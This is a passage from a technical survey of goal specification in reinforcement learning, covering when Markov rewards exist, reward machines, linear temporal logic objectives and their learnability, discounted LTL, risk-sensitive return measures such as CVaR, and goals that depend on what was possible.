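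Independence is harder to accept. If the parent doesn't mind which of the two children gets the sweet, independence implies that a coin toss is no better than choosing one. Many parents would say the toss is better because it is fairer. The limit on average cost also violates independence, because it can make a mixture better than each of its parts.

The table gives only a simplified version of temporal indifference. The exact version compares two lotteries, for any first step t and any two continuations A and B:

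(t, then A) with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B

(t, then B) with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A

There must be a number γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on t, that makes these two lotteries equally good. When γ is 1, both lotteries give the person A half the time and B half the time, and the person doesn't care which of them t comes before.

Together with the other four conditions, this leads directly to a Markov reward. The four axioms guarantee that each history has a value. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a value of 0, and let B be that empty history. Setting the two lotteries equal and simplifying then gives:

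value of (t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × value of A

Here r(t) is the value of t on its own. This is the usual rule for a discounted return. Because r depends only on the step, it is a Markov reward. The reward is unique apart from the choice of scale. Bowling and colleagues have formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

Under this rule, soup at lunch can shrink the difference between soup and pasta at dinner, or remove it if γ is 0, but can't reverse it. A diner who wants variety prefers pasta after soup and soup after pasta, so one of these preferences must break the rule. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) describes a less obvious case, in which a person chooses between £75 today and £100 in a year. According to the paper's model, adding £3 in a year to the £75 option makes the person more likely to take the £100. If £3 is better than nothing on its own, no Markov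 reward can make it worse than nothing once the person has received £75.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) used an earlier form of this condition in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They required preferences to be memoryless, meaning that a shared first step never changes which continuation is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal indifference is equivalent to this requirement if γ can be any non-negative number. Capping γ at 1 also excludes preferences that give each later step more weight than the one before.

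The theorem lets the discount factor vary from step to step, which is more permissive than the standard format. For example, it can be 0 for the step that ends a run and 0.9 for all others. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the condition to the stricter case of a single fixed discount factor.

Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the reward by asking for preferences. It sorts single steps and repeated steps from worst to best, then finds, for each one, an equally good gamble between the worst and the best. If a step is worth 1 and taking it twice is worth 1.9, its discount factor is 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. This formula doesn't work for a step worth 0, which needs a different continuation. The procedure is fast, but it assumes that the preferences meet all five conditions, whereas the linear program can detect when no reward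 exists.

### Is the reward hypothesis false?

*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, argues that natural tasks without a Markov reward disprove the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or rejecting it. The mathematical results are compatible, and the disagreement is about whether a preference that breaks one of these conditions should count as a goal.

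Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from how people behave while pursuing it. This is a good answer when people make mistakes they would want to correct. It is less convincing for the parent, who may understand independence and still want to toss the coin. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues accept that anyone who believes the hypothesis has to rule out goals whose values people can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. Designers should therefore know what they give up by writing a reward.

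### What memory repairs

The most common reply to these counterexamples is that the state was badly chosen. If the state at dinner includes what Bob had for lunch, a reward of 1 for eating the other dish and 0 for everything else expresses Alice's wish exactly. The allowed actions are either dish at lunch, pasta after soup, and soup after pasta, and this set passes Skalse and Abate's test. For the trip round the block, the state only needs to include the current direction. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) developed this reply, and Bowling and colleagues credit it with a simple way to construct states that resolves the two-action example.

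The reply works for a large class of goals. Suppose someone's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violate temporal indifference. Every history then has a value, and with a complete record of the run, the reward for each step can be the change in that value. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the value of the whole run. For "jump twice", the value rises from 0 to 1 at the second landing, so that step gets a reward of 1 and every other step gets 0.

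Memory also solves the problem of combining objectives that have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proposes a non-Markov reward for this purpose. *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba) connects the problem to procrastination.

Suppose a student has to give up one evening of films to write an essay. The essay is worth 2, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, and the films are worth 1 an evening, with a discount factor of 0.5. Compared with never writing it, the essay is worth the following at the start:

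| Evening of writing | Essay | Films given up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Third | 1.62 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Fourth | 1.46 | 0.13 | 1.33 |

The best plan is to write on the third evening. But if the state records only that the essay is unfinished, every evening looks the same, and a student who recalculates each evening will always plan to write in two days. If the state records the date, the reward for films can shrink by a factor of 0.5/0.9 each day relative to the reward for the essay, and the student keeps to the original plan.

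This only helps if the original plan is what the person wants. Bowling and colleagues mention people who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who take the $100 once day 100 arrives. A reward that depends on time can express either preference but can't satisfy both, because the person ranks the same outcomes in two different ways. Someone has to decide which ranking is the goal.

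Recording more of the past doesn't help when any of the other four conditions fails. Someone who can't compare justice with mercy still can't, and the job seeker's circular preferences still have no best option. A reward still can't express the parent's coin toss or the driver's strict priority on safety, for the same reasons as before. Even a complete record of the run doesn't help with the restaurant, because Bob never went there.

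A reward also still can't express the task of playing rock, paper, scissors at random. Alice could record the moves and reward Bob for using all three equally often, but he could then play them in a fixed rotation, which an attentive opponent would soon predict.

### What memory costs

A complete record is rarely practical. With four possible moves, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves, and an agent that treats each one as a separate state will almost never see the same state twice. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues add that a limited agent or observer may not be able to compute a reward that depends on everything so far. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out, Markov rewards also allow algorithms to use dynamic programming, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that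 can follow it.

Designers therefore try to store only what the goal requires. Storing the direction round the block doubles the number of states, but storing running totals can add far more. If the goal is to balance interest and pay over a ten-year career, and each total is a whole number from 0 to 100, the state must include the year and both totals. That gives 10 × 101 × 101 = 102,010 combinations for every original state. Peng, Tian and Fain study goals of this kind and track both time and accumulated rewards. For smooth ways of combining a fixed number of objectives, they give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy in pseudopolynomial time, meaning that its running time depends on how large the numbers are, not just on how many digits they have.

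Reward machines are finite-state automata that provide a form of memory that uses fewer resources. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that the reward becomes Markov again when the agent tracks the automaton's state alongside its own. However, *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that a finite automaton can't count visits without limit.

It also matters whether Bob himself remembers what he had for lunch. Alice could remember it for him and give him a reward of 1 at dinner whenever he chooses the other dish, without adding anything to the state he sees. Of his four simple policies, the two that vary the dish would then have an expected return of γ and the other two would have 0. This ranks the policies correctly, so in that sense her reward expresses the goal. But a standard algorithm that estimates one value for soup at dinner and one for pasta may learn nothing from it. If Bob tries both dishes equally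 often at lunch, either dish brings a reward of 1 at dinner half the time, so the two estimates are equal. Bob needs to remember his lunch too, or use a learning method that compares whole days.

The reply about memory is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a given set of states. Abel and colleagues assume that Alice receives an environment whose states are fixed, and they point out that a reward based on history raises the question of whether the states should change too. For a designer who can choose the states, the theorem is mainly a warning that they may leave out something the task depends on. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the procedure to check for this, since finding that no reward exists can reveal such an omission. The procedure doesn't identify what is missing, so Alice still has to work out that Bob needs to remember his lunch.

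## Goals that unfold over time: reward machines and temporal logic

Recording what Bob had for lunch, or which way he set out round the block, made it possible to reward him correctly, but someone had to spot the missing fact and add it to the state by hand. A reward machine makes this a standard procedure. It is a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed list of internal states, switches between them when certain events happen, and gives out rewards according to the stage it has reached. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 and developed it in *Reward Machines*. They pointed out that someone always has to program the reward function, yet the agent usually sees only its output, one number at a time. An agent that has access to the program itself may learn faster.

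### Building a machine for "jump twice"

The designer first lists propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about events. The goal "jump twice" needs only one proposition, "landing". A labelling function then assigns to each step the propositions that are true of it. Here it marks a landing when the robot starts the step in the air and ends it on the ground. It uses both the start and the end of the step because no single pose shows a jump.

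The machine needs two working states and a final one:

| Machine state | Meaning | If there is no landing | If there is a landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | no jump yet | stay in u₀, reward 0 | go to u₁, reward 0 |
| u₁ | one jump so far | stay in u₁, reward 0 | go to "done", reward 1 |
| done | two jumps | the run is over | the run is over |

Suppose the robot takes off, lands, stands still for a step, takes off again and lands again. The machine moves to u₁ at the first landing, stays there for two steps and moves to "done" at the second landing. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

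As far as the robot's body is concerned, the two landings may be the same step: the same pose in the air, the same action and the same pose on the ground. One earns 0 and the other earns 1, so the reward isn't Markov. Now let the state be a pair, the robot's pose together with the machine's state. The first landing leads from (in the air, u₀) to (on the ground, u₁), and the second from (in the air, u₁) to (on the ground, done). These are different steps, and each of them always earns the same reward. The transition probabilities of the pairs follow from those of the robot:

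P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the machine moves from u to u′ on this step, and 0 otherwise

The pairs therefore form an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it.

This needs as much memory as the hand-made counter did, still 3,000 pairs for a robot with 1,000 physical states, but the same method covers many goals. For "recharge before crossing the bridge", the machine starts in a state where stepping on the bridge ends the run without reward. Recharging moves it to another state, where crossing the bridge gives a reward of 1. A machine with a single state gives an ordinary Markov reward, and a machine without a final state describes a task that never ends. In the general version, each machine state supplies a reward function instead of one number per transition, so the designer could also penalize the robot for the force it uses.

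### What the agent gains from seeing the machine

When the robot lands for the first time, it gets no reward. But an agent with access to the reward machine can compute that the same landing in state u₁ would have given a reward of 1 and finished the task. After each real step, a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) adds an imagined version of that step for every machine state. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but changes the stage of the task instead of the target. The imagined steps are accurate because the same physics apply to the robot at every stage.

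*Reward Machines* also describes a hierarchical method called HRM, which trains a separate policy for each transition in the machine and another policy to choose among them. HRM often learns faster at first but is short-sighted. If the task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office, the policy for fetching coffee sends the agent to the nearest coffee station, even when using another one would make the whole trip shorter.

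Toro Icarte and colleagues tested both methods on small grids, a two-dimensional world of bouncing balls, and a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Each lap earned a reward of 1,000, minus a small penalty for force. Averaged over 20 training runs, the CRM agent completed nine laps by the end of training and the HRM agent about six, because HRM ran at full speed into every turning point and overshot. An agent that had the machine's state in its input but used neither method was no better than random after 30 million steps. All three agents had the same goal, so the difference came entirely from how they learned.

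HRM did better on another task, where the robot had to reach a distant point with several markers on the way and a reward only at the end. HRM gave its policies a bonus at each marker, and the robot reached the point in under 90 steps. CRM needed about 120 steps in its good runs and was unreliable, because imagining the robot at another stage of the task rarely produced a reward.

They also tried reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. It helped on the grids but not in the continuous worlds. In one version of the coffee task, shaping gives the agent a reward of 0.9 or 1 for trampling an office decoration, which ends the run in failure. The agent loses more than that by missing the delivery, so the best policy stays the same, but a person would be unlikely to guess the goal from the rewards.

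A reward machine needs a labelling function to detect the events it tracks. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) trained a network to learn both the labelling function and the machine from raw observations, including images of a grid. Their agents generally received more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, especially when the task included things to avoid at all times. However, the network learns by predicting rewards the agent has already received, so somebody must have a working reward function first. The method therefore helps an agent discover the structure of a goal without helping a person state the goal.

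### Counting without a limit

A reward machine can demand two jumps or two hundred, with one state for each count. It can't demand as many jumps as there were claps if the number of claps has no limit. Suppose the machine has 50 states. Somewhere between 0 and 50 claps, two different counts must leave it in the same state, and from then on it treats them alike, although they require different numbers of jumps. In formal terms, the reward may depend on the history only as far as a finite set of regular expressions can tell histories apart. (A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition.)

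Real runs end, so a large enough finite machine exists for any fixed maximum length. But someone has to write that machine, and the agent has to learn what to do in each of its states. Counting reward automata, an earlier extension, add counters to the machine. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program in principle, but the counters can take an enormous number of values.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead. A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can read, add to or remove from only at the top. This suits goals that require undoing steps in reverse order. In the paper's main example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and leave by exactly the same route. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in. On the way out, each move must be the opposite of the one on top, which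 the machine then removes.

The whole stack can hold any path, so an agent that sees all of it faces as many situations as there are paths. But the top symbol alone determines the next move. An agent that sees only the top has five cases to consider for each position and machine state, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues trained four agents in mazes of three sizes:

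| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, sees the top symbol | solved | solved | solved |
| Stack, sees everything | solved | not solved | not solved |
| Counters, ordinary learning | solved | not solved | not solved |
| Counters, with imagined steps | not solved | not solved | not solved |

The comparison with counters partly reflects computing time. The counting automaton stored the path as one number in base 4 and could add only fixed amounts to it, so long paths required huge numbers of additions. Varricchione and colleagues stopped runs after a set amount of real time, and these additions probably used it up.

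According to the paper, seeing just the top symbol is enough only when deeper symbols never change the value of a situation or the best action in it. In a delivery task, agents trained with a hierarchical method like HRM learned faster when they saw two symbols instead of one, perhaps because they could choose a shop with the following delivery in mind. With ordinary learning, however, the agent that saw one symbol did best, and the agent that saw two didn't learn the task. The hierarchical agents also learned to complete test runs with eight deliveries after training on runs with four, which is some evidence that they can go beyond what they practised.

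*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses the problem by having people write the goal in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers use to check whether running software behaves as intended. The language's formulas can store values in variables, so "N times A, then N times B" takes three short lines, whatever N is. One variable goes up with each A and down with each B.

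In their experiment, an agent on a grid visited a square that displayed a number N. It then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. The agent with the new formula learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Agents with counting automata succeeded only up to 3, but Donnelly and colleagues had written those automata only for values up to 3. And with N capped at 10, an ordinary reward machine could have expressed the whole task. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the formula is more convenient, because it stays the same length while an automaton needs another entry for each number.

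Donnelly and colleagues also compared their agent with one trained in an earlier framework that used the same language but hid the monitor's state. Even with N fixed at 1, that agent failed to learn reliably, because a step onto C earned a reward or a penalty depending on whether B had come first, and the agent had no record of that. But when numbers are unlimited, making the state visible gives the agent infinitely many states to learn about, and the usual convergence proofs for tables of values no longer apply.

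### Goals written in linear temporal logic

Designers don't have to draw a machine. They can write a formula and let a program build the automaton. The most common language for this is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which computer scientists have used since 1977 to state what a system should do. An LTL formula combines propositions with AND, OR and NOT, and adds operators about time:

| Operator | Name | Meaning |
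|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a is true at the next step |
| F a | eventually | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a | always | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b | until | b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step before that |

The two goals from before are short:

jump twice: F (landing AND X F landing)

recharge before crossing the bridge: (NOT bridge) U recharged

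Without the X in the first formula, one landing would count for both, just as "jump AND jump" meant the same as "jump". The second formula also requires the robot to recharge at some point, even if it never goes near the bridge.

"Water the plants every day, for ever" depends on how long a step is. If each step is a day, the formula is simply G watered. If each step is an hour, the designer can add a proposition for midnight, when nobody waters:

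G (midnight → X ((NOT midnight) U watered))

This formula requires someone to water the plants between each midnight and the next. (The arrow means "if … then".) The shorter formula G F watered, or "always eventually watered", requires only that the plants get water infinitely often. Someone could satisfy it by watering them after one day, then after two, then after four, and so on, but the plants would die as the gaps grew.

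The agent tries to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. A program translates the formula into an automaton that reads infinite sequences, and the agent learns on pairs of environment state and automaton state, much as with a reward machine. The automaton can be far larger than the formula, since the translation may take doubly exponential time. The objective also gives no partial credit, so under G watered, missing one day in 50 years is as bad as never watering.

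### Degrees of truth

Formulas that are only true or false give an untrained agent little to learn from, as with the robot arm that never happens to put its block in the drawer. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. AND takes the smaller of two values and OR takes the larger, as in the Boolean task algebra. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far, and "always" takes the lowest. A monitor updates these numbers after every step and gives them to the agent as reward. The method works on finite runs because training runs end.

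For example, an agent balancing a pole on a cart fails if the pole tilts by more than 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. A yes-or-no monitor treats every smaller tilt alike. The graded monitor scores "balanced" as 1 for an upright pole, 0.52 for a tilt of 0.1 radians, and 0 at the limit. This gives the agent more guidance, but it changes the goal slightly, since the agent now has a reason to prefer an upright pole to one that tilts within the limit.

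Adalat and Belardinelli compared the two kinds of monitor with the hand-written reward that came with each of 12 environments. They measured how far agents had completed the task at the end of each run, averaged over the whole of training:

| Task | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no formula | Graded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
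| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

On Acrobot, the yes-or-no formula was almost useless and the graded one nearly matched the expert's reward. Frozen Lake is an exception to the paper's conclusion that graded monitors match or outperform yes-or-no monitors. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in small grids a distance-based reward can draw the agent towards obstacles. The same fault made the arm press its block against a closed drawer. Their measure of completion may also favour graded formulas, because for the pole on the cart it averages the same two quantities that the graded formula rewards.

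### Why no finite run settles "for ever"

LTL describes runs without an end, but an agent, or a person checking on it, only ever sees the beginning of one. What the beginning can prove depends on the formula:

| Formula, with one step per day | Can a finite run prove it true? | Can a finite run prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| watered AND X watered | yes, after two days | yes |
| F watered | yes, on the first watering | no |
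| G watered | no | yes, on the first missed day |
| G F watered | no | no |

Only the first formula has a deadline by which every run has either satisfied or violated it. Logicians call such formulas finitary.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that these are the only LTL goals an agent can learn with the usual guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do so in every environment, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

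Their argument starts from two environments that look the same. A garden with two valves illustrates this. Either valve waters the plants, but each use carries a small probability p that the valve jams for good. One valve jams open, so the plants get water every day from then on, and the other jams shut, which cuts off the supply. The gardener doesn't know which is which, and the valves behave identically until one jams.

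The goal is G watered. Always using the good valve succeeds with probability 1. Always using the bad valve fails with probability 1, however small p is, because over infinite time the jam is certain to come. So the gardener has to find out which valve is good, and can do so only by seeing one jam. The chance that N trials pass without a jam is (1 − p)^N, and in that case the gardener can only guess. From this Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples:

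N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the gardener needs at least 16 trials if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Nobody knows p in advance, so no fixed number of trials is enough for every garden.

The same problem arises for every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, Yang and colleagues find a repeating pattern of events that satisfies or violates the formula if it continues forever. However long the pattern has lasted, a different continuation can still reverse that outcome. They then build a pair of environments in which the learner stays in the pattern until a rare event determines whether the formula is satisfied. The result holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state at will. They also prove that finitary formulas don't have this problem, by converting the goal into ordinary rewards over a fixed number of steps.

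They also ran several published LTL algorithms on such pairs. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more samples to find a nearly optimal policy 90 percent of the time.

Despite the theorem, agents can still learn these goals. In any particular garden, enough trials will reveal the good valve, but the gardener can't fix in advance a number of trials after which it is safe to stop. A gardener who knows that p is at least 0.001 can fix such a number. A shorter time horizon also helps. If the plants only need to survive a summer of 100 days and p is one in a million, even the bad valve has just a 0.01 percent chance of failing in that time, so choosing it hardly matters.

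### Making the distant future count for less

A deadline makes the goal finitary, but in plain LTL, requiring something to hold for 100 steps takes a formula with 100 terms. More compact languages exist, including a version of LTL for finite runs, but a formula can change meaning in that version. For example, on a run that ends, "always eventually watered" and "eventually always watered" both mean "watered on the last day".

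Other researchers keep the infinite formula and approximate it with increasing accuracy. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several methods that translate a formula into an automaton with extra numerical settings. As the settings approach a limit, the best policy for the automaton becomes the best policy for the formula. But the settings can never reach the limit, so in practice the agent always learns a substitute goal.

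*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) had already redefined the temporal operators so that each has a constant probability of expiring at every step. In this version, called geometric LTL, an "always" with a 1 percent chance of expiring each day lasts 100 days on average. This allows an agent to learn an approximate solution in finite time.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, object that geometric LTL is unclear when one operator stands inside another. They study a variant that discounts the operators directly. With a discount factor λ below 1:

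F a is worth λⁿ if a first becomes true after n steps, and 0 if it never does

G a is worth 1 − λⁿ if a first fails after n steps, and 1 if it never does

With λ = 0.99 and one step per day, watering the plants for 100 days and then missing one is worth 0.63, lasting a year is worth 0.97, and lasting 1,000 days is worth 0.99996. The agent can learn this goal because the choice between valves stops mattering when p is tiny. The drawback is that giving up after three years barely lowers the value, so the goal is now to water the plants for a long time rather than for ever.

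Sometimes discounting improves a formula. Plain G F watered is satisfied even if the gaps between waterings keep growing. The discounted version gives a higher value to more frequent watering, which is closer to what the plants need.

Discounted LTL can also give a plausible score to a contradictory goal. In ordinary LTL, every run violates "the lamp is always on, and it is eventually off." In discounted LTL, a run that keeps the lamp on for k steps and then turns it off scores the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. With λ = 0.99, the agent gets the highest score, about 0.5, by turning the lamp off after 69 steps. It has to count those steps, and with λ = 0.999 it has to count 693. How much the agent needs to remember therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the formula.

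Alur and colleagues prove that if every operator has the same discount factor, some reward machine gives exactly the same values as the formula. For G watered, the machine can be very simple. A reward of −1 on the first missed day, after which the run ends, gives a return of −λⁿ. This is always 1 less than the value of the formula, so it ranks all behaviour the same way. If operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. The paper compares the formats as follows:

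| Format | Memory the best policy needs | Method for a known environment | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine, discounted | finite | yes | yes |
| LTL | finite | yes | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, one factor | finite | yes | yes |
| Discounted LTL, several factors | can be infinite | open problem | yes |

### Are reward machines weaker than LTL?

Shao's Oxford thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), says that reward machines can express the same objectives as regular expressions, but are less expressive than LTL because they can't express specifications over an infinite sequence. The definitions support only part of this.

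A reward machine can track the same patterns in a history that a regular expression can describe, but it also assigns numbers and adds them up. The running robot's machine, for example, gives nine laps a higher total than six and subtracts a penalty for force. Regular expressions and LTL formulas can't do this, because a history either matches the expression or satisfies the formula, or it doesn't.

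A reward machine can run forever, because *Reward Machines* allows machines without final states. Its definition also permits a discount factor of 1. The machine that subtracts 1 on the first missed day then has an expected return equal to minus the probability of ever missing a day, so it ranks policies over infinite time exactly as G watered does.

Shao's argument is stronger for G F watered, which requires watering the plants infinitely often. If one run satisfies this formula and another matches it for n days but then never waters again, their discounted returns converge as n grows. So no discounted reward machine can give one fixed score to every run that satisfies the formula and a different fixed score to every run that doesn't. Removing the discount and giving a reward of 1 for each watering doesn't help, because any policy with some chance of watering forever then has infinite expected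 return. A policy with a 10 percent chance would have the same expected return as one with a 90 percent chance.

Conversely, some goals suit a reward machine but not LTL. Suppose the plants need water every second day, and watering on the days between is optional. A machine with two working states can alternate between "must water" and "may water", and subtract 1 if a required watering doesn't happen. No LTL formula about watering alone can state this rule, because LTL can't distinguish odd days from even ones unless the designer adds a proposition that marks them.

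## Goals about risk, possibility and knowledge

Reward machines and temporal formulas evaluate one run at a time. But one run can't show whether a gambler kept the chance of ruin below one percent, because a reckless gambler may have been lucky. A single run also may not show whether a robot could have turned back, or how much an agent has learned.

### Two gamblers with the same average

Suppose a gambler must not go broke in more than 1 percent of years. A cautious gambler ends every year with $98. A reckless gambler ends 98 percent of years with $100 and the other 2 percent with nothing. Both average $98, so a reward equal to the money gives them the same expected return, even though the reckless gambler goes broke twice as often as the rule allows.

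Economists usually model a dislike of risk with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the money, the cautious gambler scores 9.90 and the reckless one averages 9.80. To reproduce this dislike of risk in reinforcement learning, a designer would need a second reward whose return in every run is the square root of the original return.

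Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express risk aversion about the return of another Markov reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of steps the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Rescaling and shifting a return this way never changes which gamble has the higher average, so the result rules out the standard risk-averse utilities, including logarithms and exponentials.

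To see why, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and each step earns $10, $5 or $0. A run that earns $10 on the first step and nothing afterwards has a return of $10. A run that earns $5 on every step has the same return (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …), so the two runs tie. Any reward that keeps this tie must put the $5 step exactly halfway between the other two, so the first $5 can't add more reward than the next $5.

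The theorem also covers sequences that the environment doesn't allow. If the environment branches like a tree and no state occurs twice, each state reveals the whole past, and a Markov reward can express any utility. Skalse and Abate object that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not carry over to a different environment.

### Adding a running total

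A running total of the rewards so far is much easier to supply than a complete history. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), calls it the stock and updates it after each reward:

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Without discounting, this is simple addition. The designer chooses the starting stock and a function f, and the agent maximises the average of f(starting stock + return). If each apple gives a reward of 1 and the starting stock is −3, different functions state different goals:

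| Goal | Value of f(x) |
|---|---|
| Collect exactly three apples | minus the distance between x and 0 |
| Maximise the chance of collecting more than three | 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| Fall short of three by as little as possible | x if x is negative, otherwise 0 |

For the first of these goals, an ordinary reward equal to the change in f gives the agent 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for the fourth. The same trained agent can collect two apples instead if it starts with a stock of −2. Combining two such functions gives goals like keeping a total within a range, an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

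If the gambler receives a reward of −1 for going broke, the expected return is minus the probability of ruin. Every policy with a risk of ruin below one percent then ranks above every policy with a risk of one percent or more. This ranking is enough if the gambler only wants an acceptable policy.

It isn't enough if the gambler also wants to make as much money as possible within the limit. As with other limits on averages, the best policy may then be a mixture of the cautious plan and a bolder one that breaks the rule. No expected return can rank that mixture above both plans.

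The running total also can't express a goal that treats every chance of a loss as equally unacceptable. If the reward penalises losses, a 1 percent chance of a loss scores higher than a 50 percent chance, even though both fail the goal equally.

### The worst five percent of years

Investors often look at the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. In the reckless gambler's worst 5 percent of years, two-fifths end with nothing and the rest end with $100, so the average is $60. The cautious gambler's average over the worst 5 percent is $98.

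No expected utility can rank all policies the way this measure does, because the measure violates the independence condition, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change which one is preferred. For example, suppose the measure is the average of the worst half of outcomes. A certain 0 scores 0 and an even chance of −1 or 2 scores −1, so the certain 0 is preferred. If a coin toss replaces each option with a certain 2 half the time, the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the preference reverses.

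An agent can still find the best policy, using a method that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011. For the worst share q of outcomes, the measure equals the highest value, over all thresholds g, of:

g − (average shortfall below g) / q

For the reckless gambler, the best threshold is $100. The average shortfall from that threshold is $2, so the result is 100 − 2/0.05 = 60. The agent learns to minimise the shortfall for many thresholds, each with its own starting stock, and then uses the threshold with the best result.

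Ávila Pires and colleagues tested these ideas with an agent called DηN, a neural network that receives the stock as an input and predicts the whole distribution of returns. In a small grid with one square worth 2 and another worth −1, they trained 30 agents and gave each eight target totals between −8 and 7. The average return was within 0.15 of every target. In another grid, agents could choose a safe exit or a riskier one with a higher average return. They took the safe exit when the goal was to improve only the worst outcomes, and took the risky one more often as q grew. Some runs received no reward, which is a poor result at any level of caution. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors that made all actions seem equally good.

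They also trained 12 agents to finish the video game *Pong* with a chosen point difference instead of winning by as much as possible. For six targets from −4 to 2, the average error was below 0.3 points. For a target of 4, the agents averaged only 2.26, perhaps because the training data contained too few useful examples. The agents' success depended on replaying recorded steps with different running totals, much as hindsight relabelling replays steps with different targets.

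Discounting made the goal match the real score less closely. With γ = 0.997, a point scored after 25 seconds counted as only 0.32 points, so the experimenters cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. Discounting can also break the method's guarantee. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait or collect a reward of 1 and stop, and the goal is only to end with more than zero. Waiting one more step never lowers the chance of success, so the algorithm may produce a policy that waits forever.

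### What the robot could have done

Suppose a robot has to fetch a box from a cellar but must always be able to return to the front door. In one house, the cellar door opens from both sides. In another house with the same rooms, it locks behind anyone who goes down. In both houses, the robot goes down and is still searching when the run ends. The states and actions are identical, but the robot breaks the rule only where the door locks.

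Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They define a modal reward R(s, a, P), which depends on the transition probabilities P as well as the state and action. LTL can't express these tasks because its formulas describe only what actually happens. Many of them can be expressed in computation tree logic, which can describe the different futures that could follow from a state.

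Their theorem has two parts. In any one known environment, an ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. The designer puts the known P into the formula, which might give −1 for entering the cellar in an environment where the door locks and 0 in one where it doesn't. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The second part is true by definition, because "vacuous" means that one ordinary reward does work everywhere. The cellar example is therefore better evidence than the theorem for the claim that some natural goals depend on the environment.

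A record of the past doesn't help, because the robot's history is the same in both houses. If the state included whether the robot can get back from it, a Markov reward could penalise every state from which it can't, but someone would have to work that out for each state. Skalse and Abate argue that doing so by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in an environment nobody has mapped.

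They suggest that the agent learn it instead. Alongside its main task, the agent would estimate how well it could do at getting back to the start if it tried. The main reward would then be:

task reward × tanh(value of trying to return)

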